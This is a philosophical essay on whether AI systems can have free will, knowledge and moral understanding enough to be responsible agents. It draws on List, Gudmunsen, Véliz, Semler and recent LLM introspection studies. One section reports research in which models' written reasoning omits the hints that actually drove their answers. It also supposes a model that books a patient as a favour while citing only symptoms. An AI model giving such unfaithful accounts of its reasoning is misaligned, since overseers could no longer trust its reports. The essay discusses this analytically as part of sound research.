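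So a suitably equipped model can have something that does much of what a commitment does. Keshet would say that it is still not a commitment *for the model*, because the model has no point of view from which to undertake anything. That may be true, but the objection is now about whether the model's states mean anything to the model, rather than about sampling or transformers. Keshet supports it mainly by saying that there is no evidence that they do. A lack of evidence is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the states mean nothing to the model. Describing the model as a statistical procedure doesn't settle the question, since a description of a person's nerve cells wouldn't mention commitments either.

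### Two defences of machine free will

Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that an AI system has free will in a pragmatic sense if there are good explanatory reasons to see it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. His account of group agents also treats explanation as a guide to what is real. He thinks it is a mistake to look for some mysterious ingredient, or to require that a system's algorithm be random or its behaviour unpredictable.

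List argues, drawing on earlier work on human free will, that a computer could meet the condition about alternatives because whether an agent has alternatives depends on the level of description. "The clerk is considering whom to ring" is true of a vast number of slightly different states of her brain. Even if physics fixes what follows from each exact state, some of them may lead to her ringing Mr Hall and others to her ringing Mrs Brook. Both options are therefore open at the level at which people talk about clerks and their plans. The same could hold for a computer, since one description of what a software agent is trying to do can cover many different states of its memory.

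This kind of openness is common. "Someone has tossed the coin" also leaves heads and tails open, although the exact motion of the coin may settle which it will be. List can reply that a coin has no goals and controls nothing, so it fails the other two conditions. That seems right, but it means that whether a decision is one's own depends mostly on those two conditions, and what they require is also disputed.

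Frank Martela of Aalto University in Finland has applied List's three conditions to software agents built on language models. In the abstract that Sarah Hudson published in a news release, Martela and colleagues consider agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way of acting. Such an agent can set goals, break them into plans and refine its tactics in response to what happens. The Debrief reports that Martela's two examples were Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer. Martela concludes that such agents have "functional" free will. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explains that one judges this from the outside, and that a thing has free will if people can understand its behaviour only by assuming that it makes free choices.

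Voyager's behaviour may not require this assumption. The language model in Voyager proposes what to try next, and the agent keeps the small programs that worked and reuses them later. Knowing its current goal and what it has tried helps an observer predict that it will look for iron after making a stone pickaxe. But its developers gave it a standing instruction to discover as many different things as possible, and the goals it sets all serve that instruction. An observer has to treat Voyager as pursuing goals, but may not have to treat it as free to reject the one its developers gave it.

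*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, also holds that he conflates free will with a merely functional kind of autonomy. It cites research in which people attributed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. List could answer that people may be wrong about what free will requires. It matters more for Müller's argument that even List does not consider free will in his sense enough for moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires the ability to make moral judgements. A chess program comes close to meeting his three conditions for free will, because it has a goal, considers alternatives, and bases its moves on its evaluation of them, yet nobody blames it for the moves it makes.

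Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, set a higher standard. They argue that an autonomous agent needs a range of worthwhile options and has to choose by values it has examined and endorsed. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later, which is too little choice for him to direct his own life. They compare current AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, since developers impose a system's values through training and the system cannot critically revise them. That would be a problem even for a machine whose states meant something to it.

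### Does design undermine choice?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä note that many arguments that robots can't be responsible rely on robots lacking some ability, which engineers can promise to add later. They therefore suppose that engineers have already built robots that are conscious, have emotions, and can reflect on their values. They argue that even these robots would not be responsible, because of where their characters came from.

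One argument about whether robots can govern themselves relies on a case by Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth is equally talented but cares about many other things, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann but cannot persuade her. He hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. The two women's present psychology is alike in every relevant way, but many people think that only Ann governs herself. If they are right, self-government depends partly on history, and examining only a robot's present abilities could not show that it governs itself.

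Hakli and Mäkelä argue that it makes no difference that Beth had values before the dean intervened, while a robot has none before its engineers start work. Mele calls a value *compelled* if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange this itself, and he holds that a being could have compelled values from the moment it came into existence. Even a robot that learns needs some goal to make it learn, such as maximising a reward. Because its designers gave it that goal and it cannot discard it, Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot's responsibility is undermined for any action that stems from the goal.

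This reasoning counts against people as well. Nobody chose to dislike pain or to want company, and few could stop. Hakli and Mäkelä say that only some kinds of external influence are a problem, but they also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. If so, a desire that evolution gave people and that they cannot get rid of is as compelled as one that an engineer gave a robot.

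*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) uses a different test, under which a system is not a moral agent if its rules, and whatever supplied them, always trace back to people outside the system. A mousetrap deserves no praise for catching a mouse, because people supplied all its rules. A program that learns also fails the test, because people wrote the part that does the learning. The paper proposes that adult humans pass because they are among the suppliers of their own rules. Adults do shape their own principles, but with abilities and habits that began with other people, so a critic could ask why a learning program may not count as a supplier too.

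In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Zacharus Gudmunsen (2023) divides the possible replies into two kinds. A *hard-line* reply is that Beth is responsible after all. Frankfurt took this view because he thought responsibility depends on what a person is like now, however she came to be so. Those who give a *soft-line* reply accept that Beth is not responsible and look for the feature of her history that explains why. Suppose, though, that the dean had arranged before Beth's birth for her to grow up with Ann's values. Fischer gives a soft-line reply when scientists reprogram an adult, but a hard-line one when they program somebody from the start. He thinks the way that person reasons can still be his own, because there was no earlier self to override.

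In the 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen thought he had found a difference between designed agents and ordinary people. He proposed that an agent is not responsible for an action if somebody else's action is its *causal source*, meaning the cause most strongly and reliably connected to it. When a woman decides to travel home, her own decision is normally the causal source of the journey. Her parents' decision to have a child was also necessary, but it is only weakly connected to where she goes on a particular day. Designers' actions, in contrast, are usually the causal source of what their machines do, so he concluded that no existing machine was responsible, though one that evolved under something like natural selection might be.

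By 2025 Gudmunsen had become more permissive, arguing that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories restrict how they could be designed more severely than others. This claim is about what is possible and doesn't imply that anyone has built such an agent. It is still a serious problem for Hakli and Mäkelä, who need design itself, or at least any design that engineers could practically carry out, to rule out responsibility.

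His older test also gives a less definite result for language models than for the machines it fits best. If an engineer programs a robot arm to weld a certain seam, her decision explains the weld better than anything else. When a language model offers Mrs Brook an appointment, its developers' decisions explain why it is polite and why it won't reveal other patients' records. They explain much less well why it picked Mrs Brook, since the developers had never heard of her and the notes about her pain led the model to choose her.

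### Is upbringing any different?

Parents also try to give their children values, starting long before a child can agree or object. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves imagine a soldier's son who takes over his domineering father's values and becomes a mercenary. After years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine this story about a robot.

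The son's later choices seem to be his own because his father, who tried very hard to shape him, still left him able to question the result. Gudmunsen thinks a child brought up in a cult that punishes every doubt would probably not be autonomous in many of its actions. If so, some kinds of upbringing leave people responsible and others do not, and the same may be true of design. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023), Simon Courtenage regards design as a kind of hidden manipulation that excuses machines. He thinks companies are not excused in this way, because their human members can overcome the way the founders designed them. But he concedes that a sufficiently weak design, if there could be one, might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible.

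By this measure, training a present-day language model is a strong form of influence. Parents can't simply set a small child's values, because the child has its own temperament and other people influence it too. As the child grows, its parents have to give it reasons, which it can reject. Developers adjust a model's internal numbers directly, test the result, and repeat until the behaviour is close enough to what they want. A user may later persuade the model that one of its answers was unfair, but its internal numbers usually stay the same, and it starts the next conversation from what its developers gave it, unless the software has stored a note. The mercenary's doubts, by contrast, stayed with him and changed what he valued. This difference comes from how companies currently build and run their models. A developer could let a system keep what it learned from argument and change its initial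 values, but would then find it harder to promise customers what the system would do.

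## Knowledge: what a responsible agent must be aware of

Müller's second step also requires a responsible agent to know what it is doing. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, tied praise and blame to what people do voluntarily, and held that nothing a person does because of ignorance is voluntary. He meant ignorance of the particular circumstances: what the person is doing, to whom, with what instrument, with what result, or how hard. In his examples, one man mistakes his own son for an enemy, and another kills someone with a drink meant to save him. Aristotle thought that nobody sane could be ignorant of all these things at once, and that nobody could fail to know who was acting, since it is himself. A fixed-rule controller lacks even that knowledge, because nothing in it represents the controller itself.

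Aristotle held that ignorance doesn't always excuse. A man who doesn't know that cruelty is wrong still acts voluntarily, and people blame him for that ignorance. A drunk man may not know what he is doing, but he acts *in* ignorance rather than *because of* it, since the drink explains what he does. When someone does act because of ignorance, the act is involuntary only if he regrets it once he finds out what he did, and people then pardon or even pity him. If he doesn't regret it, Aristotle calls the act "not voluntary". By this standard, a machine that is incapable of regret could never act involuntarily.

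An agent can know the circumstances of its action without being responsible for it. Aristotle held that animals and small children act voluntarily but not from choice, and a dog that steals sausages presumably knows, in some sense, that it is eating.

### Four kinds of awareness

A hotel cleaner pours descaler into a bucket of bleach. The mixture gives off chlorine, and a guest in the next room falls ill. The cleaner may have lacked any of four kinds of knowledge. She may not have known what she was doing, because somebody had filled a water bottle with descaler. She may have known what both liquids were but not what would happen when she mixed them. She may have known about the gas and the guest without seeing that they gave her a moral reason to stop. Or she may not have known what else she could do, because she was unaware of a safer product in the cupboard.

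A self-driving car's planner has counterparts to three of these. It represents the car's position and movement, predicts what will happen on each path, and compares many alternatives. But it represents the moral importance of a collision only as a weight in a sum, just as it does the discomfort of a bumpy ride. Even if engineers make the collision weight a thousand times larger, it is hard to see how the planner would then know that people matter more than comfort. Whether anything without feelings could know this is a separate question.

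Müller's requirement that an agent "know" is stricter than the one most philosophers of responsibility use. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, they usually write of awareness or foresight, and analyse both as true belief. Gideon Rosen gives one reason for not requiring knowledge. Suppose a man believes that it is wrong to read his sister's letters, but his grounds are too weak for this to count as knowledge. If he reads them anyway, his lack of knowledge does not excuse him. So a responsible machine would need beliefs about what it was doing, but not well-founded certainty.

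Awareness also overlaps with control. Most philosophers treat them as separate conditions, but Mele and some others treat awareness as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that an agent recognise reasons illustrates the overlap, because someone who does not know that a patient is in pain cannot treat her pain as a reason. When Müller says that a device neither chooses nor knows, he may therefore be giving two reasons that partly overlap.

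### Culpable ignorance

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a doctor who honestly believes that a drug will do his patient no harm. The patient has a heart condition and dies. The doctor had received literature warning of this danger but was too lazy to read it. He is to blame for the death because he is to blame for not knowing that the drug was dangerous. Philosophers call this *culpable ignorance*.

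The usual explanation traces the blame back to an earlier choice. When the doctor put the literature aside, he knew that such papers sometimes contain warnings and that patients depend on his reading them. Manuel Vargas has objected that in many apparently simple cases the agent could not have foreseen the results of the earlier choice, so tracing only leads back to more ignorance. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, gives two replies to Vargas and argues that the problem is much smaller than it looks. Some philosophers hold that blame must trace back to something the agent did in full awareness that it was wrong, and they accept that blame would then rarely be justified. They would have to excuse the doctor if he had never thought about his unread post.

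For most machines, tracing leads to people. If a car's camera software fails to recognise a horse-drawn carriage, the failure traces back to the engineers who chose its training data, not to any neglect by the software. A language model that uses tools is a little more like the doctor, because it can look things up. Suppose it deletes a folder without opening a file in it named "read before deleting". It could have opened the file, and would then have kept the folder. But its ignorance is culpable only if it had a duty to check, and whether a machine can have duties is the question in dispute.

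### Formulas for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a *degree of blameworthiness* between 0 and 1. It depends on how much the agent could have reduced the chance of a bad outcome, and at what cost. For an action a, an alternative b and a bad outcome O:

δ = max(0, P(O if a) − P(O if b))

blameworthiness of a relative to b = δ × (N − max(0, c(b) − c(a))) / N

P is the probability before the action, and δ is the extra risk that a brings compared with b. If a is no riskier than b, δ is 0. The expected costs of the two actions, c(a) and c(b), can include effort, danger or distress. N is a number greater than the cost of any available action, chosen by whoever makes the judgement. A larger N makes cost matter less. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives.

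Suppose a car can brake lightly, with a 30% chance of a collision, or hard, with a 5% chance. Hard braking jolts the passengers, so we give it a penalty of 1 and light braking a penalty of 0. Let N be 10. The extra risk of light braking is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. To account for the penalty on hard braking, we multiply this by (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9, so the blameworthiness of light braking is 0.225. Someone who took the jolt more seriously might set N at 2, which gives 0.125. A car that brakes hard has a blameworthiness of 0 even if it hits somebody, because its only alternative carried a higher risk of collision.

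The car that brakes lightly scores 0.225 whether or not it hits anyone, because the formula depends only on the prospects before the action. To judge moral responsibility, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add what the action caused and what the agent intended. The cost term is there for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him.

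Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a definition meant for existing AI systems. An agent who does a is responsible for O if two conditions hold:

1. The action a caused O.
2. By the agent's own probabilities, some alternative b would have made O less likely, or b would have left O equally likely but made it less likely that the agent's action was its cause.

The second half of condition 2 deals with cases such as a firing squad of ten. Each member believes the prisoner will die whether or not he himself fires, so none of them could have lowered the chance of the death. Nobody would be responsible for the death if only that chance counted, but each member could have avoided being a cause of it by not firing.

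For condition 1, Beckers defines causation roughly as follows. An action causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome, or if a chain of such links connects them. The agent must also have had another possible action that would not have produced the outcome along the same chain. Suppose the car brakes lightly and hits a cyclist whom it would have missed by braking hard. The car is responsible because light braking caused the collision and carried a 30% risk of one, compared with 5% for hard braking. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which here is the 0.25 difference between those risks plus a weighted term for any extra chance that the car's own action would cause the collision. The jolt to the passengers does not affect responsibility, because Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame and leaves such drawbacks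 to a future definition of blame.

### Whose probabilities?

We calculated 0.225 from two probabilities and a cost, and the result would be the same wherever those numbers came from. Suppose a controller follows a fixed rule to brake lightly whenever an obstacle is more than twenty metres away. Engineers could measure on a test track how often each kind of braking ends in a collision, put 30% and 5% into the formula, and get 0.225, even though the controller contains neither figure. The formula gives a number for anything to which we can assign a set of actions and some probabilities, including a revolving door that can turn fast or slowly. That number measures how much blame an agent deserves only if the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, or beliefs it ought to have had, and we cannot use the formula to determine whether a system has any beliefs.

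Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner present the probabilities as the agent's uncertainty before acting, but they allow other probabilities where the agent's own would excuse too much. A driver who has drunk several bottles of beer may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and the careless doctor thought his drug was safe. For the doctor, they use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the literature. This is fair because he could have read and understood it. The controller cannot believe anything, so there are no probabilities it ought to have believed.

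Beckers's definition uses only the agent's own probabilities, so it explicitly requires a system with beliefs. Beckers simply assumes the control condition, counting any action that results from the correct running of an AI system's program as under the system's control, a standard by which Müller's two-line braking rule controls the brakes.

The cost-comparing planner is a better candidate for having beliefs than the controller. It may really contain the figures 0.30 and 0.05, revise them when the road turns icy, and use them to steer. A critic can still say that 0.30 has only derived meaning, which comes from the engineers who read it. Language models give researchers more to investigate because they also produce statements about what they are doing.

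### Can language models report their own states?

People normally know what they are doing without watching themselves. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this central to her account of intentional action in *Intention* (1957). A woman filling a kettle can say that she is making tea before anyone could tell from her movements. A language model can produce a similar sentence, but that sentence, like the model's apologies, may only imitate the training text.

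In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted states in models and checked whether the models reported them. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. To find a pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations that followed the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and had said it detected a thought before writing the concept's word.

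Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. So its reports sometimes depend on its internal state, but they usually fail. In one trial where the planted concept was "ocean", the model reported nothing unusual but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey did not explain the set-up and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. He also warns that models may invent many of the details they add, such as how the thought "felt".

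Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to knowledge of one's own actions. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident. But if he had planted the pattern for "bread" in its activations before the answer, it more often accepted the word as intended. Planting a different word, or planting "bread" after the answer, did not have this effect. This suggests that the model relies partly on a trace of what it was about to say, which is plausibly similar to remembering an intention. However, after accepting the word, the model made up an explanation of why it had thought of bread.

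Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the first experiment measures. A model might detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is in its own activations. To test this, they added a condition in which the text told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, and they left its activations alone. Only Anthropic can access Claude's activations, so they used models whose internals anyone can inspect. Two of these, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. Both also attributed the obsessive text to an injected thought. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tests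 don't show that models can introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

A later experiment kept the text constant, so the model could not use it to work out the answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) marked ten positions in a prompt and planted a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none", and only its first word counted. Guessing among the positions would have been right 10% of the time. On average, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54% of trials, LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%.

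These figures are inflated, since the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials. LLaMA also reported a position in 37% of trials in which the researchers had planted nothing. But they traced the reports to a few *attention heads*, which are parts of a model that combine information from different places in a text. When they redirected certain heads to another position, the models tended to name that position instead, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. Zou and colleagues disagree with Singh and colleagues about what should count as introspection. Zou's group thinks detecting an internal anomaly can count, provided that the report depends on the internal change and does more than put it directly into words.

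Even on the generous reading, finding an anomaly at the sixth position falls far short of knowing what one is doing. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) bears more directly on reasons for action. According to Lindsey, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The models could then report fairly accurately how much weight they gave each feature, without seeing any of their own choices. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett's group accepted that the models might be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they happened. Stored knowledge may be enough for responsibility. A man who knows that he gives in to pushy salesmen can take a friend along to the car dealer, even if he never notices himself giving in.

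### Does the stated reasoning match the cause?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test this, they ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, often a wrong one. If the hint changes the answer, it was part of the cause, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

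Written reasoning often fails the test. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the answer switches to the one in the misleading hint while the reasoning stays almost the same. Information has then passed from the question to the answer without going through the reasoning.

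*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This makes sense, because the model then computes its answer partly from the steps it has written. The same review cites work from 2026 in which models kept reasoning at length after they had settled on an answer.

Failing to mention a hint in a quiz does not show that a model is unaware of what it is answering. A similar omission would matter more in the clinic. Suppose the model offers the free appointment to Mr Hall because a note mentions that he plays golf with the director, but its written reasoning discusses only his symptoms. The model may represent that it is booking Mr Hall. But the booking is wrong because it is a favour to a friend of the director, and if nothing in the model represents it as that, the model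 does not know what it is doing in the sense that matters morally.

### People's mistakes about their own reasons

People fail similar tests. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently attributed their choices to things that had not caused them. In one, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right and praised its quality. Almost none accepted that its position could have influenced them.

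In a 2005 Swedish experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. They then used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the other face and asked people why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. This is close to what Lindsey's model did with "bread".

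We usually think the shoppers were responsible for their choices. They knew that they were choosing stockings and could have taken another pair, and this was enough, even though they were wrong about why they preferred the pair they took. If being wrong about their reasons does not exempt people from responsibility, it cannot by itself exempt a language model. It can still provide an excuse. A manager who marks down applicants with foreign names but sincerely believes he is judging their experience is less to blame than one who does it on purpose, at least until someone shows him figures that reveal the bias.

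The test for reasons-responsiveness also gives indirect evidence of whether a model knows what it is doing. If the model that is about to delete a folder goes ahead when it reads that the folder is a spare copy, but stops and asks when it reads that no other copy exists, it is responding to what it would be deleting, to what would follow and to the option of asking first. A person who behaved like this would have at least three of the four kinds of awareness. As with the clinic's messages, a language model may be responding only to the wording, but no one could get even this kind of evidence for the two-line braking rule. The test gives little evidence of the remaining kind of awareness. If the folder holds a widow's only photographs of her husband, the model could write that losing them would be terrible for her whether or not it understood why.

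## Whether moral understanding requires feeling

Someone who has grieved knows something of what a widow goes through when she loses the only photographs of her husband. If machines feel nothing, they lack this knowledge, and some philosophers conclude that no machine can understand why deleting the photographs would be wrong. Müller's revised list of conditions for moral agency includes sentience. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz has defended this condition in detail, and Jen Semler has argued against it.

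### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It complains about the cold without feeling cold. Philosophers, most prominently David Chalmers, use zombies to argue that consciousness is something over and above the physical body. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses them to argue that a being without feelings does not make sense as a moral agent. A moral zombie gives to charity, protects some people and betrays others, as human beings do, but it never feels pleasure, pain, guilt or sympathy. It could clearly do much good and harm, but doing harm is not enough to make something a moral agent, since a hurricane can do harm too.

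1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that an action would hurt someone.
2. To act for such a reason, a being must understand what it means to hurt someone.
3. Only a being with some experience of pain and pleasure can understand this.
4. To act for a moral reason, a being must also value something.
5. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
6. So a being that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent.
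7. Algorithms feel nothing.
8. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Step 6 follows from premise 1 combined with either premises 2 and 3 or premises 4 and 5. A critic therefore has to answer both the point about understanding and the point about valuing.

To support the point about understanding, Véliz imagines a woman asking a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, it is doubtful that it moved for the reason she gave. People can sympathise with kinds of pain they have never felt, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour, but they need some sense of what pain and pleasure are like. When they imagine injuring somebody, they remember what being hurt feels like and flinch, which both informs and motivates them.

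The point about valuing comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Véliz argues that a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping is only following an instruction. It has no desires, so it does not want to relieve the stranger's aching arms. Its values, as engineers call them, are items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance as in a self-driving car's planner. She thinks nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them properly without feeling, so she rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents.

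One might object that anything that behaves exactly like a moral agent is one. Véliz replies that programmers can give a machine only stand-ins for moral reasons. A robot with a rule against making people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and if its programmers added an exception for vaccines, it would make a mistake in some other case. This may be true of robots, but it does not apply to the zombie, which by definition vaccinates children whenever a person would. Véliz also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build them will escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful, but it cannot show that the zombie is not an agent. Her case against the zombie therefore depends on premises 3 and 5.

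### A robot without experiences

Semler imagines engineers asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any sophisticated ability except phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something. This is broader than sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, because seeing a square may feel like something without feeling either way. A robot without phenomenal consciousness therefore could not be sentient. It could still have *access* consciousness, meaning that it can use information in memory and reasoning. Semler argues that such a robot could have the four capacities that moral agency most plausibly requires.

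The first is **action**. To act intentionally, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief does not feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. Some philosophers define desire in terms of the pleasure of getting what one wants. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect and cannot be part of the desire. She prefers to define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and a robot could have such states.

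The second capacity is having **moral concepts**, such as wrongness and pain. The robot must be able to use them accurately in sophisticated ways, and probably to distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. People can know what sandpaper is without having touched any. Pain is a harder case because how it feels seems central to what it is, but we also have a concept of pain that we apply to other people. A robot with that concept would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

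The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares someone without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can say which things are red, but he thinks she cannot grasp how colours relate to moods. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue calms people and even why.

The third capacity is **responsiveness to moral reasons**. Suppose the robot could get home sooner by a path on which it would injure a bystander. It has to notice the danger, count it as a reason against that path, and take the other one because of it. Semler argues that the robot needs the information about the danger, and could get it from a description as well as from sympathy. Véliz thinks an agent must "feel the pull" of a reason. Semler replies that people often decide without this feeling, and sometimes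 have to act against their feelings because fear and self-interest can mislead them.

A robot that looked up every case in a rulebook might respond to moral reasons without knowing why they mattered. Semler therefore adds **moral understanding**, and takes her test for it from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and work out what follows in similar cases. For example, someone who understands why she should not read a friend's diary can see why she should not read his messages either, and why reading them might be fine if he had asked her to. These abilities are not feelings. Semler also distinguishes *cognitive* empathy, representing what somebody feels, from *affective* empathy, feeling it with them. She argues that cognitive empathy can supply everything the robot needs for a moral decision.

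### From a little feeling to none

Semler gives several examples to show that moral understanding goes beyond people's own experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally. A person who has been sad but never depressed should not claim, on that basis, to understand depression. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

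Véliz can accept all of this, because everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler admits this gap, and also that nothing known to exist has moral understanding without consciousness. But she claims to have shifted the burden of proof to her opponents, who must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how having felt a little pain makes up for what is missing.

A defender of Véliz could answer that someone who has burnt a finger knows that pain is bad because of how it feels, and can think of worse pain as more of the same. The robot knows that people avoid pain and pay to be rid of it. But people avoid pain because it feels bad, not the other way round, so the robot would lack the explanation that Hills's test requires. Semler could reply that the robot does have the explanation, since it knows that pain feels bad to people and can use this in its reasoning. Someone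 blind from birth can likewise explain that a driver crashed because the sun dazzled her. However, the blind person has other senses to compare with sight, while the robot has no feelings to compare with pain. Premise 3 depends on whether that makes the robot's explanation empty, and I know of no uncontroversial way to settle this.

The point about valuing raises the question of moral motivation. Semler first notes that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the view that people act only for their own benefit, for instance to feel pleasure. If people sometimes do what is right regardless of how it will make them feel, then moral motivation need not aim at a feeling. But Véliz can also reject egoism, because a feeling can motivate an action without being its aim. A father who runs into the road after his son does so because he is afraid for the boy, not to make himself feel better.

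Semler's other, better reply is that the robot can have desires, including the desire that other people do well, and may have more of these than selfish ones because it gets no pleasure from pleasing itself. Hume's claim that beliefs motivate action only together with desires supports premise 5 only if desires have to be felt. Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that without emotion all of an agent's options would be "on an equal footing". That may be true of people, but a chess program ranks some moves far above others without feeling anything. It is still disputed whether a lasting tendency to protect people, with no feeling behind it, amounts to caring about them.

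### Is this moral agency in the true sense?

Someone could grant that the robot has all four capacities and still deny that it is a moral agent. Semler uses "moral agent" to mean a genuine source of moral action, which can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She asks her critics why only conscious actions should count, since people do many things unconsciously, such as pressing the brake while driving. But a critic can say that the driver is a conscious being even when she brakes without noticing. Semler herself distinguishes between what an agent needs in general and what it needs on each occasion.

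She also concedes that her argument will not persuade those who base responsibility on emotions. This matters for Müller's first premise, which gets much of its support from what Strawson and Darwall say about blame and guilt. Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. Whether the zombie can hold itself to account depends on whether that requires *feeling* guilty or only recognising the wrong and trying to repair it.

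### A woman who has never felt pain

Suppose Nora was born unable to feel physical pain. As a child she learnt that burns damage the skin and make other people scream. If she presses a hot iron against her brother's arm during a quarrel, few people would accept that she could not understand what she was doing to him.

Véliz writes that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires "experiential knowledge of pain". If Véliz meant only bodily pain, Nora would be a counterexample. But Nora has been lonely, frightened and disappointed, so she knows what it is like to want an experience to end. If these experiences count as pain, she meets Véliz's condition. She also meets Semler's, because she knows what burns do to people and why that matters to them. Her case shows that Véliz needs a broad notion of pain, but not which of the two philosophers is right.

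To separate their views, we would have to suppose that Nora has also never felt lonely, afraid or pleased, and so on until she has never felt anything. At some point, many people would begin to doubt that she understands what she did. But they may be doubting that anyone with so few feelings could behave as Nora does, and the example stipulates that she does. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) makes the related point, about zombies, that observation alone cannot settle whether phenomenal consciousness is part of being a "complete" moral agent or merely tends to accompany moral agency.

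### A psychopath who knows the rules

A man sells worthless investments to pensioners. He can explain that this is wrong because they trusted him with savings they need, but their loss has never bothered him or given him any reason to stop.

Véliz uses the example of psychopaths to answer the objection that machines lack moral agency only because they are not yet intelligent enough. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they lack remorse and sympathy. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, she holds that they are not full moral agents. If that is right, the ability to state and explain moral rules is not enough to make a person or a language model a moral agent.

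Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, however, so they show at most that sentience is not sufficient. Véliz accepts this and claims only that sentience is necessary, partly because nothing could feel guilt or compassion without it. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that being less sensitive to pain may make them less sensitive to other people's suffering. The correlation only weakly supports this, because something else could cause both the pain tolerance and the callousness.

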